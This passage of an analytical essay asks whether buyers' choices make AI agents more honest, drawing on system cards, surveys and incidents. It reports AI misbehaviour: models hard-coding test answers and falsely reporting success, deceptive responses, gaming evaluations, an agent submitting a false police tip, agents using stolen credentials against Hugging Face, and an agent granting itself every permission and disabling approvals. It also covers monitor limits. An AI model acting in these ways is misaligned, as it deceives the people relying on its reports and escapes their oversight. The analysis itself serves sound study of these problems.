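The evidence that trust kept falling as use rose is less clear. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, so the new answers aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has some stake in the result, because its public site competes with AI for programmers' questions.

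A bigger problem is that buyers who distrust AI may still be bad at detecting its faults. Suppose two programmers each receive 100 pieces of AI code, 20 of them faulty. One catches 16 of the faults before using the code, has little trouble afterwards and says in the survey that she trusts AI. The other catches 4, spends weeks repairing the damage and says that he distrusts it. He looks like the more demanding customer in the survey, but his agent would get four times as many failures past him as hers would past her.

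Falling trust suggests that people are noticing some failures, since a common complaint in the 2025 survey was code that is almost right. Such complaints could push developers to improve, which is encouraging for the optimists. But these surveys cover AI tools as a whole, so they don't show whether dissatisfied programmers switched from a less honest agent to a more honest one, as the argument requires. Daily users' greater trust could mean that they have learned where AI works well, or that people who already trust AI use it more.

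### A false tip in Philadelphia

People may not connect a harmful act with an AI agent, even when the act leaves a written record. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the page's form as if it might have information about a case.

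The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, so it had never reached them.

The spam label prevented harm, but it also removed the best chance of a detective noticing that something was wrong. Even a detective who read the tip would probably have blamed a prankster, while Anthropic was much better placed to trace it to Claude. Anthropic described several kinds of unwanted action on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

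No customer had ordered the tip, so the case doesn't measure *d* in an ordinary sale. It does illustrate a weakness in relying on reputation, because the bad publicity came from Anthropic's decision to investigate and disclose. A developer that never investigated would probably have kept its reputation.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Buyers can check some work almost perfectly by asking the agent to deliver its software with a proof that the software has a certain property.

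Such a proof begins with an exact statement of what the software must never do, like reading memory outside the space reserved for it. The agent then writes an argument in small logical steps, and a separate program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If any step fails, it rejects the proof, however persuasive the agent's report is.

Experts can write such proofs by hand, but slowly and at great expense. If agents take over this work, more computing power will make some software cheaper to verify as well as to write. That would weaken the forecast by Catalini and colleagues that unchecked work will keep growing, at least for this kind of software.

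The protection covers only what the statement covers. A program that never reads the wrong memory can still give wrong answers.

In the database example, the engineer could demand a proof that every row arrives and that converting each new date back produces the old one. Suppose the old system stored 03/04/2026, and the agent read it as 4 March when the company meant 3 April. The date would still convert back to 03/04/2026, so the proof would be valid, but every such date in the new database would be wrong. Somebody who knows how the company writes dates still has to specify correctly what the proof must show.

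### AI reviewers and what they miss

When nobody can write down exactly what good work is, a buyer can have a second AI review the result. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also found many of the faults that the scientists later found, including a general conclusion drawn from a handful of failed measures.

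But the reviewer listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers disliked, so a buyer who used only that tool would have misjudged the drafts.

The experiment can't provide an error rate for the stricter reviewer, because both papers were bad. A program that rejected everything would have done equally well. To measure the error rate, researchers would need to include some good papers and count how many the reviewer rejected.

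Human experts are an imperfect standard too. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If specialists disagree that often, a company that hires one to judge an agent's research shouldn't expect a reliable verdict.

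AI reviewers did better on plain facts. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the supervising agent caught it each time. The supervisor had been told to double-check the helpers and could compare their claims with the data. The sample is small and includes only the cases the researchers found.

Anyone searching for bad conduct must also decide where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 records of Claude's security tests, done after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across those records in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

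The company then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search may also be better at finding known incidents than unfamiliar ones.

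Adding reviewers helps if they miss different faults. If an agent's reviewer misses 20% of faults and a second reviewer independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If both miss the same faults, 20% still get through.

Investigators of an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to private code under a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A buyer who relied on a vote among the reviewers would have counted both in the attacker's favour.

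### Work that gives no quick answer

These checks suit some kinds of work much better than others. A proof checker can handle mathematics and any software property that somebody can state exactly. Automatic tests cover a wider range of software less thoroughly, and a company can compare converted records or accounts with the originals. In each case, an agent can do more work without the buyer having to read much more, provided the agent can't tamper with the check.

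Forecasts can be easy or nearly impossible to judge. A shop that asks an agent to predict next week's sales of 2,000 products will have 2,000 results within days. It can check how accurate the agent is, and whether the forecasts it calls 90% certain come true about 90% of the time. A company that asks whether to enter a foreign market gets one recommendation, and the outcome also depends on exchange rates, competitors and the company's own managers. If the agent advises against entering and the company stays out, it never learns what it would have sold.

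## What buyers have paid for and what developers have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Since 2025, these cards have included rates of cheating and false reports. If competition makes agents more honest, those rates should have fallen as companies began paying for agents.

### Anthropic's tests for cheating

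Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, often hard-coded its answers, writing programs that recognized a test and returned the expected result instead of computing it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 three months later, it compared all three models.

In one task, the model had to write a program for calculating integrals, but one of the four tests expected a wrong number. Sonnet 3.7 hard-coded the expected numbers for all four tests, then reported that every test passed and listed the special cases as a feature. When researchers told it not to hard-code anything and to report faulty tests, it still hard-coded the wrong number. Opus 4 also cheated at first, but it mentioned in its report that the test looked wrong. With the extra instruction, it left the program correct and reported the faulty test.

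The table shows how often each model cheated.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to cheating, judged by an AI classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 4% probably overstates the improvement, because Anthropic built that test from problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had cheated. Suppose two models each cheat on 100 problems out of 1,000, but mostly on different ones. If the test contains only the 100 problems on which the older model cheated, the newer model will look almost honest, even though both cheat equally often. The impossible tasks avoid this bias, and the new models still cheated on them half the time unless told not to.

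Buyers also had to rely on Anthropic's calculations. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks when told not to, then corrected the figure to 19%. The corrected system card still said that Opus 4 followed that instruction better than Sonnet 4, although the new figures showed the opposite.

To bring the rates down, Anthropic trained reviewers to spot cheating, repaired training tasks that rewarded it, made the instructions match the rewards and ran the new tests throughout training. Optimists would predict this response. But Anthropic's chapter on cheating attributes the work to tendencies the company had observed in Sonnet 3.7, especially in its coding agent, Claude Code, and doesn't mention customer complaints. Complaints may still have played a part, since a company that sells a coding agent hears from programmers every day.

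The later results are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible tasks when told not to cheat, as mentioned in the account of Garriga-Alonso's essay. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the rate was 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview. All three rates exceed Sonnet 4's 7%. Yet Mythos Preview cheated less than every previous model, according to the same summary, so either the test had changed or the comparison left out the Claude 4 models. In a similar test where the model operated a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to (31.6%) than without that instruction (24%).

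A newer measure is much closer to the engineer's morning report. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card on how often models summarized their coding work dishonestly. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Developers usually build such tests to provoke failures, so Sonnet 4.6 was probably much more honest in ordinary use. Still, such a large drop is the best sign in Anthropic's record that a developer can make reports more truthful when it works on them.

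### OpenAI's faults that came back

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Its o3 model sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up earlier experiences. While training the next model, GPT-5, OpenAI gave it coding jobs it couldn't finish, broken tools, and questions about missing images, then rewarded it for admitting the problem.

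The table combines those results with OpenAI's published figures for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The tests may not be identical between the two cards.

| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
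| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |

GPT-5 improved most on tests that resembled its training. In ordinary conversations, its rate of deceptive responses fell by a little more than half, but someone who gets 50 responses a week would still get about one deceptive one. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* also found that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as its predecessor, averaged over 24 test settings. But in 14% of samples the model showed awareness that it was in an alignment test, so Apollo Research couldn't rule out that it behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

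Two of these improvements didn't last. By GPT-5.2, the model was again describing missing images more than half the time, and 89% of the time if the user demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over saying that it had no image. Commercial pressure could produce this fault, because a customer whose software expects an integer notices at once when the model sends an apology, but may never notice that an integer is invented.

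The rise on coding tasks is less alarming than it looks. Some tasks didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was given, and it tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this arguably benign, since the model was at least trying to do the job.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was more deceptive than GPT-5.4 in some categories and less deceptive in others. In coding work for OpenAI's staff, it misbehaved slightly more often, though almost always in minor ways. For example, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own. GPT-5.5 was also more accurate, but the size of the improvement depended on whether OpenAI counted claims or responses. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each one.

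The next large improvement came in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. Sol was also ten times as likely to fail to admit that a search tool wasn't available. OpenAI also had both models repeat 54,218 tasks from its own staff in a simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, and minor misbehaviour, such as overclaiming success, in 13.6% of Astra's and 19.5% of Sol's.

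Those counts may understate how often Astra misbehaved. The monitor relies on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Astra may have misbehaved less, hidden more or done some of both. OpenAI also found that the most destructive acts would usually be visible from the model's actions alone, so the fall in serious cases is more believable than the fall in minor ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

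Astra also showed signs of recognizing the simulation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown such signs, which answers part of the objection.

OpenAI kept changing its tests. It split the missing-image test into strict and lenient versions for GPT-5.2, and for Astra it raised the number of categories of misbehaviour from 6 to 11. It built one new test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Customers contributed most clearly to a test of factual accuracy, which OpenAI assembled from conversations where users had reported a mistake. Astra repeated the reported mistakes much less often than Sol did.

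So developers do respond, but often to their own monitoring and to security incidents. That weakens the claim that buyers select honest agents but doesn't refute it, because a developer may look for dishonesty out of concern that customers will leave if they find it first.

Competition also hasn't eliminated cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models from several companies and found that all of them exploited loopholes in their tasks. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate. The same training makes agents better at long jobs, so developers can make cheating more common while improving what customers buy.

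### Why companies chose Claude

Claude's low rate of cheating would support the optimists' argument if it were why companies buy Claude. In December 2025, Kahn collected companies' reasons for choosing Claude.

Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Many business customers also thought Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing dangerous instructions. Kate Jensen, then the head of Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers trusted Claude to do what they asked.

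Most of the named customers gave other reasons. Figma, which makes design software, was impressed by the code Claude wrote. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models. IBM liked Claude's work with old programming languages. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to compile a clinical trial report in about 10 or 15 minutes, down from at least 12 weeks. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning largely because it performed better at tasks that businesses care about.

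None of these buyers mentioned whether Claude admits its failures. They may have included that in "trust", or had too little experience with long delegated jobs to care about it yet. Security against outsiders is also different from honesty towards the customer, since an agent can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still claim to have run tests it never ran.

The timing of Claude Code's growth is also a problem for the argument. Claude Code went on sale in February 2025, the month Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, and greatly increased the company's business. So programmers were adopting the agent while it ran on the model that cheated on about 80% of impossible tasks. Dishonest reports clearly didn't stop its growth, though it might have grown even faster with honest ones.

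The sales figures from that time are less reliable than they look. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, surveyed businesses and estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed those numbers. The two companies' own reports to investors put them much closer together, with Anthropic earning $3.1 billion and OpenAI $2.9 billion from the services businesses use to build on their models. By February 2026, Anthropic's total revenue was running at $14 billion a year, which confirms that it was growing but not what caused the growth.

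Claude was also much more expensive than its rivals, which is a good sign by Klein and Leffler's reasoning. But Kahn expected businesses to become less willing to pay extra as the models grew more alike, and IBM's Rob Thomas said that a product built only on Claude would probably have missed its target price.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, comes closer to measuring candour. It asks models factual questions and records how often a model that can't answer correctly guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know. Its autumn 2026 figures vary widely between models.

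| Model | Developer | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

If each model could answer 600 out of 1,000 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 16. But the models don't all know the same amount, which matters to a customer because a model that guesses more often can still give fewer wrong answers. A model that knows 900 of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gives 59 wrong answers, while one that knows 400 and guesses on 11% of the rest gives 66.

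Guessing didn't keep models out of the top ranks. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in late October, nine points above Argon, although it guessed nearly three times as often as Argon did. Buyers who choose by overall rank will therefore give little weight to guessing.

Buyers don't obviously favour candid models either. Google, whose models guessed least, had the smallest share of the three in Menlo's survey. The comparison is rough, because the survey was about a year older than the tests and covered earlier models. Google might also sell even less if its models guessed more. But if businesses were strongly selecting for models that admit ignorance, the market leaders' models would probably show some sign of it.

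Rankings can also mislead buyers about the product they will get. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra were the best the model achieved at any effort setting, which controls how long it thinks. A customer who pays for a lower setting may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that re-running tests under different conditions takes little time and helps with marketing.

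How often a model guesses on factual questions is only a proxy for how honestly it reports its work. A model that admits it doesn't know the population of a small town may still report that it checked 300 tables when it checked 40. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 made about as many factual errors as earlier models, but its rate of deception fell by four fifths in ordinary conversations and rose on coding tasks, which suggests that one kind of honesty can change without the other. To choose an honest agent to move a database, a buyer would need to know how often agents misreport that kind of work.

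### Approving less and paying for completion

Customers also decide how closely to watch an agent. The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask before it does anything important, such as sending an email or spending money. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices full of confusing instructions and tempting mistakes. When the agents had to follow rules about when to ask, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3%.

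Approval therefore made much less difference with the better agent. A customer who learns this from experience may reasonably stop reading the approval requests, particularly if the first 500 were harmless. Developers are making it easier to skip them. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second AI model can review risky commands in place of the user.

But the customer then loses the clearest view of what the agent is doing. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code and merge the result. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requests for approval. A busy user might have been pleased with how smoothly it ran. If customers check an agent less as they come to trust it, they become less likely to notice a false report just when the agent starts doing more important work.

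Contracts can also weaken honesty. Some sellers charge only for tasks an agent completes, but customers can still pay for a failed task if it counts as complete under the contract's measure.

Suppose a company pays a developer $2 for every customer question that the developer's agent resolves, and counts a question as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a person within a day. The agent can answer 600 of 1,000 questions. If it passes the other 400 to a person, the developer earns $1,200. If it gives confident wrong answers instead, and half of those customers give up or don't notice the mistake within a day, the developer earns $1,600.

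A refund for false resolutions would help, but it has to be larger than the original price. If the company discovers a quarter of the 200 false resolutions, the developer must pay back more than $8 for each one discovered to make the lies unprofitable. The company could also pay a smaller fee when the agent promptly admits it needs help. That would reward honesty directly, though an agent might then give up on questions it could have answered with more effort.

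### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of two older industries helps explain when buyers' choices improve safety. Self-driving companies with better safety records did better commercially, while social media companies faced no similar pressure. They attribute the difference to how easily people could trace harm to a particular company. When a driverless car hits someone, the place, the time and the company involved are clear. If a teenager becomes depressed after years on several apps, nobody can easily say which company was responsible, or whether any of them was.

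Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also points out that the good example, self-driving cars, took more than two decades. Companies improved the cars by driving them, collecting data and driving in harder conditions, but safety limited how far they could go at each step. AI agents for office work face no comparable limit, and their developers release new versions every few months.

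Waymo's record in 2026 mostly supports the comparison, because the company sells safety and is growing, as the optimists hope. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company was giving more than half a million rides a week.

Regulators, as well as passengers, kept Waymo careful. On 11 November, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The state acted before anyone was hurt. Passengers could hardly have done the same by switching to a rival, because most of them had never seen the closure and had arrived safely.

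Harm from agents' work can be easy or hard to trace. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company can probably identify it from the logs. But if an agent gives slightly bad advice to thousands of managers, the damage will look more like that from social media, with many possible causes and no obvious culprit. No regulator monitors agents converting databases the way the highway patrol monitors roads.

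### Promises that customers don't pay for

*Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile by Perrigo, quoted the company's co-founder Jack Clark as saying, "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In 2022, Anthropic had held back its first chatbot for more safety testing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo thought the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

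Anthropic had also pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped this would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. This supports the case for competition, since rivals copied a safety commitment that no law required. But Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, warned that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

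In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision doesn't prove Strait right about the motive, because a company might also conclude that pausing alone achieves little if its rivals carry on. Whatever the motive, market selection protects this kind of commitment least. A customer who wants an honest report about a database gains nothing from a promise to stop developing AI at some dangerous point. If Anthropic kept the promise, that customer would have to wait longer for a better model or buy one from another company, while everyone would benefit, including people who had never paid Anthropic.

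That same month, Amodei said that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years, and he said the company was trying to keep up that growth. He had previously said that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". A developer that believes this will find it very hard to stop alone, however honest its agents are with the people who buy them.
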